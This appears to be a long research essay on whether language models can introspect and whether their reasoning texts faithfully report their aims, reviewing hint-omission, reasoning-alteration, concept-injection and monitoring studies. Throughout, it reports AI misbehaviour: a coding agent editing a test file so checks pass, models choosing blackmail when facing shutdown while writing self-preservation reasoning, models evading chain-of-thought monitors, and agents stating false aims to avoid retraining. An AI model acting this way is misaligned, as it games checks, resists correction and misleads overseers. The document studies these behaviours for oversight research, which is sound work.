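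The reply "to make the code correct" has to be judged as a description when it is taken as an account of the edit, because it came too late to settle the edit's aim. It could still work as an avowal about the next step. If the user says "Then please correct the code", an agent that has just claimed this aim may be more likely to restore the test and repair the program.

### Training a model to report on itself

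Developers could also train models to report their own states, as Robert Long suggested. Perez and Long (2023) propose a way to do this in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, with the aim of learning whether AI systems have experiences, desires or other states that would give people moral obligations toward them.

Perez and Long would start by training a model on questions about itself whose answers developers can check, such as whether it knows the answer to some question, how it would reply to a given prompt, or which part of the input most influenced its answer. Checking some of these answers would require better tools for reading activations. The developers would keep whole categories of question out of the training and use them as a test. For example, a model trained on questions about its uncertainty and performance might be tested on questions about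 its internal representations. If it did well, they would ask it questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether it has desires. Perez and Long reason that the model has already learned the concept of desire from text, and that the training has taught it to apply other concepts to itself correctly.

The model could score well without introspecting, by recalling published facts about itself or by watching its own output. Perez and Long would therefore remove text that describes the model from its training data where possible, and limit how much step-by-step reasoning it can do before answering. They would also train a second model for comparison, on similar questions that call only for outside knowledge. It might learn the average score on a school mathematics test, for example, where the first model learns its own average score. Both models would then answer the question about desires.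 If $p_1$ is the probability that the first model claims to have desires, and $p_0$ is the probability that the comparison model does, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, the odds are 1.5 and about 0.43, and their ratio is 3.5. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that something the first model learned about itself supports the claim, and a ratio well below 1 would count against the claim.

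Since then, several groups have trained models to report their internal states, with some success according to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). The last step, extending that accuracy to questions about desire, is still the hard one, because nobody could tell from a model's answers if it had failed. Comșa and Shanahan also object that nobody knows what mechanism the training would produce, so researchers might end up with evidence for a "mysterious" faculty without knowing how it connects states to reports. Perez and Long would check the activations for states that match the reports, but admit that the methods are immature.

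The proposal looks more promising for aims than for experiences. Developers can check statements about aims against the model's choices, so they could use aims as one of the test categories. The unchecked questions would be about situations that nobody can safely arrange, such as the model having real power and no supervision. Some of Perez and Long's own questions are already close to questions about aims, for example whether the model tries to seek out or avoid any information or input.

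The training itself could change the aims, however. A model can truthfully report a preference only if it has that preference, so rewarding both truthfulness and the report of a preference could give the model the preference. Perez and Long give the example of a romantic chatbot whose users like it to have preferences. They argue that if the training could only have added preferences, a model's denial of a preference after training is good evidence that it lacked the preference before. Training that rewards truthful denials has the opposite effect, so a model's claim to have a preference is then more informative than a denial.

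Perez and Long also warn that a system may say false things about itself to get something, such as claiming that it will be sad unless a user helps. This is a particular problem for statements about aims, because an agent that expects its developers to train away an aim has a reason to name a different one. Better introspection would not remove that reason. Perez and Long would train models for truthfulness as well as introspection, and would withhold from models trained to introspect any tools that could do damage.

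### Is there anyone to make the report?

Daria Zakharova, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that a model's reports would not be introspection even if they depended reliably on its states. Introspection gives self-knowledge, she argues, so it requires a subject who has the states and knows them as its own. She compares a chatbot's reflections to a fictional character's diary, which may be detailed and convincing although the character does not exist.

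Zakharova also holds that introspection takes time, so the subject has to persist while it happens. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and that different data centers may handle different steps. Derek Parfit held that a person persists through overlapping memories, beliefs and intentions, each linked to earlier ones by the right kind of cause. Zakharova thinks a record of the conversation, which the system rereads at each step, is not the right kind of cause.

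She anticipates the reply that a subject could introspect even if it existed only while the model computed a single token. Comșa and Shanahan give another reply, treating a whole response as one operation by one entity, the conversational agent, so they had Gemini write the sentence and judge its temperature in the same response. They concede that a report about an earlier turn is more doubtful.

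The steps are also linked by more than the record. A model writing a token uses the activations from earlier tokens, which would be different in another model reading the same text. Changing data centers does not break this link, just as moving a half-finished calculation to another computer does not make it a different calculation. Aims could last even longer if they depend on the weights, which are the same in every conversation. So there could be a lasting state to report even if there is no lasting subject in Parfit's sense.

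Zakharova's other main objection is about the basis of the reports. Shoemaker noted that people can be wrong about whether what they feel is hunger, but if they feel it in the usual way, they can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Gemini's judgment of its temperature lacks this immunity, because Gemini could have judged a sentence by another model in exactly the same way. It could therefore sensibly ask whether the high temperature is its own. Zakharova compares Gemini to a person who rereads a muddled paragraph and concludes that its writer must have been anxious. The person could reach that conclusion in the same way whether or not they wrote the paragraph.

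This objection is strong against the temperature case, and also against the coding agent's reply if the agent based that reply on the record. An investigator could paste the record into a different model and ask that model what it had been trying to do. The reply might well be "to make the code correct", even though that model never made the edit.

But the objection does not apply to every possible report. Zakharova explains that Evans traced this immunity to the source of the information. A person's sense of where their limbs are carries information only about their own body. The activations of a running model likewise carry information about that run, so a report that met Lindsey's internality criterion would have the right kind of source. Researchers can copy activations from one run into another, and the model might then mistake the copied state for its own. Evans considered similar cases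 in people, such as an apparent memory that derives from someone else's past. He concluded that these are not genuine memories and do not show that ordinary memory is open to the same error.

Zakharova adds that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A smart heating system measures the temperature in every room, adjusts itself and sends the readings to the owner's phone, and nobody thinks it introspects. She may be right not to call self-monitoring introspection, but an agent's statements about its aims could still be as useful to an investigator as the readings are to the owner.

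## Does the reasoning text do the work it appears to do?

If the coding agent's line "the grader only runs these tests" worked as inner speech, the edit to the test file depended on it. If the line was a report, it should reveal something about what led to the edit. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, because these have known answers and researchers can count how often a model gets them right.

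Researchers can test reasoning text by adding a hint to a question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and looking at the cases in which the model switches to B. If the reasoning text in those cases doesn't mention the professor, it has left out something that affected the answer. That counts against the text as a report, though it may still have helped the model reach B.

In the other kind of test, the researcher alters the reasoning text or cuts it short, then lets the model finish. The text is load-bearing if altering it changes the answer, and decorative if the answer stays the same. An unchanged answer is evidence that the model did not use the text to reach it. But decorative text could still accurately describe a computation that the network did without it, so the same text can fail this kind of test and pass the first. The behavioral reading is consistent with any of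 these results, because it is only the claim that training made such text likely.

### Hints that the text leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models would give plausible reasons for an answer that a planted bias had produced, without acknowledging the bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, tested models trained to reason at length. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), those models acknowledged using a hint less than 20 percent of the time. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, since Anthropic reports that the reasoning texts that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it. Anthropic also found that models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

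How often a model mentions a cue that changed its answer depends heavily on the model and the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven types of cue. When a cue changed the answer of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, R1 mentioned it 59 percent of the time for one type and never for another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained as a reasoning model, mentioned it at most 7 percent of the time for any type.

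Newer models mention hints much more often, but mainly in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched for words that refer to the hint, and found them in 93 percent of the reasoning texts of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its answers. An investigator who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint. For R1, the search found such words in 95.5 percent of reasoning texts and 72.5 percent of answers. A keyword search is a crude measure, but the gap for GPT-OSS-120B is far too large for that to explain it.

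*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting a hint does not show that the reasoning is unfaithful. It says hint tests assume that a network's computation could be written out as a step-by-step narrative, when it may not have that form. This is a fair point about small influences, since any account of a decision leaves some out. It is less reassuring when the omitted factor decided the answer, because that is what an investigator most wants to know.

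A hint that the reasoning text never mentions can also affect the answer through that text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked a model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a professor's wrong suggestion and 100 times without it. They picked 40 questions on which the suggestion had a clear effect, and for each one they found a reasoning text that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the suggestion from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that text, and let it finish the reasoning 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

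The more of this reasoning text the model started from, the more often it gave the professor's answer, even though the professor was no longer in its input. The share usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The suggestion also made the model reconsider less, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in its reasoning. These texts were bad reports, because a reader could not have learned about the professor from them, but they did carry the professor's influence to the answer. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, and describe something similar when a model screens job applicants. Its reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender, but the applicant's name affects which arguments it raises.

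### Altering the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues established the second kind of test as standard in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut reasoning texts short or added mistakes to them, and their results suggested that the text often had little effect on the model's answer, especially in larger models.

Jia and Mu ran a more detailed version in September 2026. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. In arithmetic problems they changed a number or an operation. In other problems they inserted a false statement, such as one that confidently asserted a wrong answer or ruled out the right one. The model could then ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

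The table gives the percentage of cases in which the error carried through to the answer, followed by the percentage of questions the model originally answered correctly. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
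| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 / 86.5 | 22.3 / 74.8 | 40.9 / 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 / 55.3 | 62.8 / 40.8 | 65.5 / 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 / 38.5 | 2.7 / 52.4 | 16.8 / 20.2 |

Gemma's and Llama's reasoning text affects their answers more on tasks they find harder. The kind of alteration made to the text matters much less. When a number in the text was changed, Gemma's answer followed the change in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school problems and in 64.5 percent on a harder arithmetic task. Within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for global facts.

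A model can still get easy sums right after someone alters its written reasoning, because the question is still in its input. For example, a model that can multiply 47 by 83 in its activations doesn't need the written line "47 × 3 = 141", so it can answer 3,901 even if someone changes the 141 to 144.

The BBH figure for Gemma is probably too high. When two people checked a random sample of cases by hand, the error had carried through in 24 percent of BBH cases, 15 percent of MMLU cases and no GSM8K cases. The benchmarks rank in the same order as before, but the differences are smaller. Jia and Mu also used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and only models with nine billion parameters or fewer.

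An unchanged answer is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model does not use its reasoning text. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has evidently read the altered line and is using the text, even though its answer stays right. Jia and Mu could not reliably separate such corrections from cases in which the model ignored the error. They had a model sort the cases in which the error had not carried through, and the share it counted as ignored ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on how they worded its instructions. The distilled DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason, followed errors least often on the MMLU and BBH questions, perhaps because it checks its work more. If so, its low rates do not show that its reasoning text is unused.

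The inserted sentences may be a problem too, because the model would never have written them. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into its reasoning that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some the model had produced itself when it continued many times from the same point. The handwritten sentences and those from other models barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Tests that rely on handwritten errors may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning text affects what the model does.

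Most of these experiments concern sums and facts, but Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, studied judgments about whether a request for a music playlist broke rules on harm or hate. They inserted flawed steps into the reasoning of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and tracked its activations along a direction that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. When a flaw changed the model's verdict, the activations shifted for many steps afterwards; otherwise the effect was small and soon faded. So in judgments too, some reasoning text seems to affect the verdict while other text does not, and the difference seems to be visible inside the network.

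### Text written after the answer is fixed

Many reasoning texts continue long after the model has settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are far larger than Jia and Mu's models. At successive points in a reasoning text, they tried to determine the model's final answer in three ways. They trained probes to predict it from the activations, made the model answer at once, and had another model, a monitor, judge whether the text so far had reached an answer.

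On MMLU questions, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor became accurate only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the course of the text. A value near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model forms it. R1's value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS's values were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, some of its text kept reasoning toward an answer the model had already formed.

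Boppana and colleagues also found that sentences in which a model backtracks or has a sudden realization occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large change in the expected answer. A sentence like "Wait, that's wrong" was therefore a fairly good sign that the model's answer was in doubt at some point, although the sentence and the change did not reliably occur at the same moment. Text can be useful evidence of such doubt even if it doesn't determine the answer.

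Li, Yang and colleagues tested nine open models on seven sets of problems in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026). At each step, they compared whether the model had committed to the right answer with whether its text had stated that answer. They counted a model as committed once the right answer's probability, read from its activations, passed 0.3. Commitment and text matched on only 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches, the probability had stopped changing while the model went on writing what looked like reasoning.

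Replacing the text that came after the model had settled changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing nearby steps did more damage. Cutting the reasoning off at a step after the model had settled gave the right answer 7.8 percentage points more often than cutting it off at a random step. The second result is less convincing, because these steps tend to come late, and a later cut leaves more of the reasoning in place.

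In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found that models often move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy.

The position of a sentence in the reasoning therefore matters. If the coding agent had already chosen to change the test file, a later passage about whether the check might be mistaken may have had no effect on that choice, however thoughtful it looks. Stopping the agent at different points and making it act at once would show when it made the choice.

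### Tasks that need the text

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that omitted hints are less alarming than they look. A model can use a simple hint, such as the letter of the answer, without writing anything about it, and in their experiments models often did. But when using the hint took several steps, models rarely benefited from it without showing this in their reasoning text. They concluded that a monitor can rely on reasoning text if the task is too hard for the model to do without it.

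This fits the finding that models depend more on their reasoning text when tasks are harder, but text that a model needs is not always a good report. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which the model demonstrably needed its reasoning text, yet a monitor reading that text failed to find what it was meant to detect.

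METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) addresses the more practical question of whether the reasoning text contains enough information for developers to monitor models, and its experiments suggest that the text might. METR treats the text as a scratchpad, a view close to the inner-speech reading.

The argument from necessity applies to some aims better than others. An agent trying to steal a password over forty steps without leaving a trace in the logs would probably have to write down parts of its plan. Editing a test file requires no such plan, but agents often write about it anyway. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors reading reasoning text caught reward hacking on coding tasks very reliably.

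### Which steps readers think mattered

An investigator who reads a reasoning text usually forms a view of which sentences led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested how accurate these views are in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They took the reasoning texts that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for grade-school math problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later one. Readers then saw the later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose deletion changed it.

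In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model's reasoning included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters". The earlier sentence that led to it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that earlier sentence, the model began a different one about what it should find first. A reader would naturally have picked the sentence that restates the problem and mentions 60 meters.

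The 80 readers, all with university degrees, were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Nobody got more than 48 percent. The most popular choice was right on 40 percent of the questions, so pooling answers helped only a little. Readers did better with R1 (37.8 percent) than with Qwen3 (20.9 percent).

These results mean less than they appear to, because the experiment counted a deletion as important if it changed the content of the next sentence, even if the model would have solved the problem just as well. On such easy problems, many sentences could be reordered without affecting the answer. The question was what the model would write next, but the readers may have been thinking about what the solution needed.

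Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a September 2026 study, measured the effect on the final answer instead. They used the formula

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the question and the reasoning so far, and $a$ is the next step. $V(s)$ is the chance that the model will end up with its original answer if it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that chance once it has written $a$. They estimated the chances by letting the model finish 50 times from each point.

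In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of a point. The two sentences look equally important, but the first changed nothing. The second led the model to find a sign error, which raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent ($A = 0.42$).

In math solutions by a small Qwen model, only 1.8 percent of steps clearly changed the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, and the best scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for this task did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but reached only 10 to 20 percent of the achievable score on correct ones.

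Steps outside the 1.8 percent may still be needed. If a model would reliably write a step anyway, writing it does not change the chances of the final answer, even when the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of working out part of a logical expression. Their measure finds steps where the chances shift, while deleting or altering a step tests whether later text depends on it.

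Du and colleagues also had the model judge the narrators of 100 anecdotes in which most readers thought the narrator had behaved badly. In one version, the prompt hinted that the narrator had done nothing wrong. Without the hint, 58 percent of the reasoning texts contained at least one turning point, compared with 15 percent with it. The hint settled the verdict before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that openly mentioned the hint usually had no effect.

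If the setup of the task had already inclined the agent to edit the test file, its line "the grader only runs these tests" could accurately state a fact that influenced it, even if writing the line made no difference to what it did next. A monitor would be right to flag the line, but it shouldn't assume that the agent would have behaved better without it.

### Who grades the reasoning

During training, some developers hide a model's reasoning text from the people and programs that grade its answers and actions. If graders saw the reasoning, training would shape it as it shapes the answers, and an agent might write "I should fix this properly" because graders reward such statements. Hiding the reasoning gives an investigator less reason to suspect that it was written to earn a good grade. The gap between reasoning and answers that *Lie to Me* found would be expected if grading had mostly shaped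 the answers, though it could have other causes.

Hiding the reasoning text from graders does not make it accurate, since rewards for good results still strengthen whatever text came before them, as Schlinger, Blakely and Xiang pointed out. Habits that a model learns for its answers may also spread to its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

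Developers can also train models to write less padding. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a probe to detect steps written after a model had settled on its answer, and gave no reward to responses with many of them. This reduced padding by 11 to 100 percent, depending on the task and the model, without reducing accuracy. Penalizing length alone made the problem worse. The amount of padding therefore depends partly on training, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

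### Text that names an aim

When researchers alter a step in a model's arithmetic, they can check whether the answer changes. The effect of a sentence like "I want the tests to pass" would show instead in what the agent chooses to do. Macar and colleagues' study of blackmail comes closest to testing for such an effect. In the scenario, which other researchers had designed, a model faces shutdown and discovers compromising information about an employee. Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning texts from each of four models, all leading to blackmail, and sorted the sentences into types. One type expressed self-preservation, for example "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and another planned the blackmail.

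For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from the point just before it. Models often return to an idea that someone has removed, so the researchers repeated this until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They then compared the outcomes, which ranged from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown, using

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

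where $P(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ without the idea, $Q(x)$ is its probability with the sentence in place, and the result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them changed the outcome by only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were equally likely and the only outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a change in the probability of blackmail from 50 to about 46 percent. Planning sentences mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are closer to rationalizations than to causes, and that self-preservation may not drive the blackmail.

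The first conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from it, because an aim in the weights can affect behavior even if the model never writes about it. To find out whether self-preservation matters, researchers would have to remove the threat of shutdown from the scenario and see whether the blackmail stops. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also questions the scenario because it made the harmful act the only way for the model to achieve its goal. The models may have been solving a problem rather than trying to survive.

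A similar experiment could show whether the coding agent's sentences about its aims affect what it does next. Researchers would collect runs in which the agent writes something like "I just need the tests to pass" before it acts. They would restart each run many times from just before that sentence, until they had enough continuations in which the agent wrote, in its own words, that it wanted a correct program, and enough in which it named no aim. All the continuations of a run would start from the same text, and so the same activations, and only the random choice of tokens would separate them at first. A difference in what the agent did next would then be due to what it had written.

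*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) suggests a useful refinement. It alters reasoning so that one particular new answer should follow, then checks whether the model gives that answer, not merely whether its performance gets worse. For the agent, a stated aim of writing correct code should lead it to repair the program and leave the test file alone. The researchers would need tasks on which the two aims call for different actions. They should also replace some sentences unrelated to aims, to see how much the agent's choices vary anyway.

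If the agent's choices changed with the stated aim across these tasks, the sentence would be affecting what the agent does, and an investigator could treat it as part of what gives the agent that aim. If the agent edited test files equally often whatever it had written, the sentence would have no effect on that behavior, though it might still be a true report of an aim that influences the agent without it.

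## Does a report depend on the state it describes?

A stated aim that has no effect on what an agent does next could still be a true report if the agent would have said something else had its aim been different. To test this, an investigator has to identify the aim without relying on the agent's answer, then change the aim while keeping the conversation identical. Researchers can now do both for simple states, such as a single active concept in a model, and have begun to do so for preferences.

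### Carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two routes at once. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers had found a different one in the network.

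The model learned to add by predicting how sums end, and it learned to talk about addition by predicting how people explain it. Next-token training does not require the model's explanations to match how it adds.

The researchers trusted their tracing over the model's account because they could test a trace by intervening in the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes another case from the same study. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that component with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld note that this kind of tracing uses a substitute network, which researchers train to imitate the original and whose parts are easier to label. But the answer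 "Sacramento" came from the original model, so the test is also evidence about that model.

### Adding a concept to a running model

The addition question is about how a process went, and the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study also did badly on questions of that kind. Lindsey asked Claude models the simpler question of whether they could tell that a concept was active in them. The technique, concept injection, has three steps.

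The researcher first needs the activation pattern of a concept, such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average, which removes whatever all such requests have in common. The researcher then adds the result to the activations at one layer while the model processes a different text:

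$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the recording for the concept, $\bar{a}$ is the average recording for the other words, $h$ is the activations at the chosen layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. In this last step, the model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and it must answer whether it detects one and what it is about. Nothing in the text shows whether this trial has an injection.

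Another model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition ruled out cases where the model inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models he tested claimed to detect one. A claim of detection is therefore much more informative than a denial. If a model reported 20 percent of injections and never raised a false alarm, and half of all trials had an injection, a "yes" would make an injection certain, while a "no" would still leave a 44 percent chance of one.

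The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones left it unable to talk about anything else. When the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection plainly affected what the model wrote, but the model did not report it. In another trial the model began to deny an injection, but changed its answer after writing "amphitheaters" in the middle of the denial.

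Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say "yes" by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". The model did not say "yes" more often. Another test addressed the possibility that a model claims a detection so that it can mention the concept. The prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials. It did far worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said "yes" in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent without, and only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept.

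In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected a concept into models while they read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept when asked what they were thinking about, and could still copy out the sentence when asked for that instead, so the injection had not merely made them misread their input.

Lindsey is cautious about these results because the models usually fail, concepts aren't injected in ordinary use, and the mechanism could be shallow and specialized. The models also described their injections in colorful terms, for instance as a light that someone had turned on in a dark room. His experiment can verify that a model noticed and named the concept, but not that the rest of the description is accurate.

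### From the pattern to the "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They found two groups of components. One group, which they call gates, pushes the model toward its default answer, "no". The other, which they call evidence carriers, lies in the layers soon after the injection and responds more strongly to stronger injections. Active evidence carriers suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on the same gates.

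A tendency to agree with people may contribute to the model's reports of injections, but it cannot explain all of them. If the model said "yes" only because some concept patterns happen to resemble whatever makes it agree, then when adding the difference between two concepts led it to say "yes", subtracting that difference should not. Macar, Yang and colleagues tried both with 1,000 pairs drawn from the concepts that the model detected well. In 23.3 percent of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both cases. Agreement may still play a part, since one direction in the activations accounted for much of the variation between concepts.

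The ability to detect injections came from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Macar, Yang and colleagues also tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1 and found that training on example dialogues did not teach it to tell the two kinds of trial apart. It learned to do so when it was trained to favor the better of two answers, and its false alarms fell to about zero.

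Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability it creates. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and researchers can remove the direction in the activations that produces refusals. Removing it from Gemma raised the model's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent. Macar, Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts at all, and so deny the ones they detect. This is a reason to distrust a model's denials even if it detects its thoughts well.

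### "Apple"

A path from the injected pattern to the "yes" does not show that the model knows what the pattern is. The injection could simply push the model to write the right word, as in Lindsey's example of "love". The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. The table compares their results with Gemma's. For Qwen and Llama, it gives the highest rate at any layer and counts only answers coherent enough to judge.

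| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

In all four rows, detection is far more common than correct naming. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three times in four, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had been dimly aware of the content, they should have guessed something related, such as "river" for "ocean".

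Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change the models' ability to name an injected concept more than their ability to detect the injection. Before the question, they put the concept word in the model's own side of the conversation, for example "Bread." where it would have said "Ok." This helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect an injection. When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, it named the concept far less often. They conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then work out what it was by other means, or make it up. Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found that Gemma names the concept using mechanisms in later layers that are largely separate from those it uses for detection.

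Even the detection result is less clear than the zeros in the last column suggest. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where Qwen said "yes" more often about itself. At one of these, Qwen also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the real question more often than to either of these, so some effect seems to remain, but part of the "yes" rate comes from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions while something is disturbing the network.

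This matters for aims because an investigator wants to know which aim an agent has. An agent that could tell only that something in it was unusual would be of little help, especially if it then named the most ordinary aim it could think of. For a programming agent, that might be "to make the code correct", which is as generic a guess as "apple".

### When only the prompt is strange

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my present state is unusual" are true in the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model is responding to. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight condition", in which they left the activations alone and changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

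Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. They also frequently called the gaslight trials injections. That alone is a weak objection, because the models could only answer that there had or had not been an injection, and neither answer fits a prompt that tells the model it has an obsession. So Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that the text had been manipulated. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 also failed. Every wording the researchers tried that worked with two answers failed with three.

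Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models cannot introspect, only that success with two possible answers is no evidence that they can. The models they tested may also be worse at introspection than Claude Opus 4.1, which nobody outside Anthropic can test in this way. And a system might be aware of a state without knowing where it came from, just as people often notice a tune in their heads without knowing where they heard it. The researchers accept this, so they do not treat knowing the source as a test of introspection. They object that nothing yet shows that the reports are about the activations at all.

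Singh and colleagues also found a fault in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. That experiment computed labels from a model's own activations, showed the model labeled examples and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. Ji-An and colleagues took success as a sign that the model could monitor those activations. The texts described everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her, and the labels depended on activations along a direction that separated wrong acts from innocent ones. A model could therefore do well by judging whether the act was wrong. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the wrong and innocent labels before computing the direction, so that it no longer matched anything in the meaning of the texts, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the most common label.

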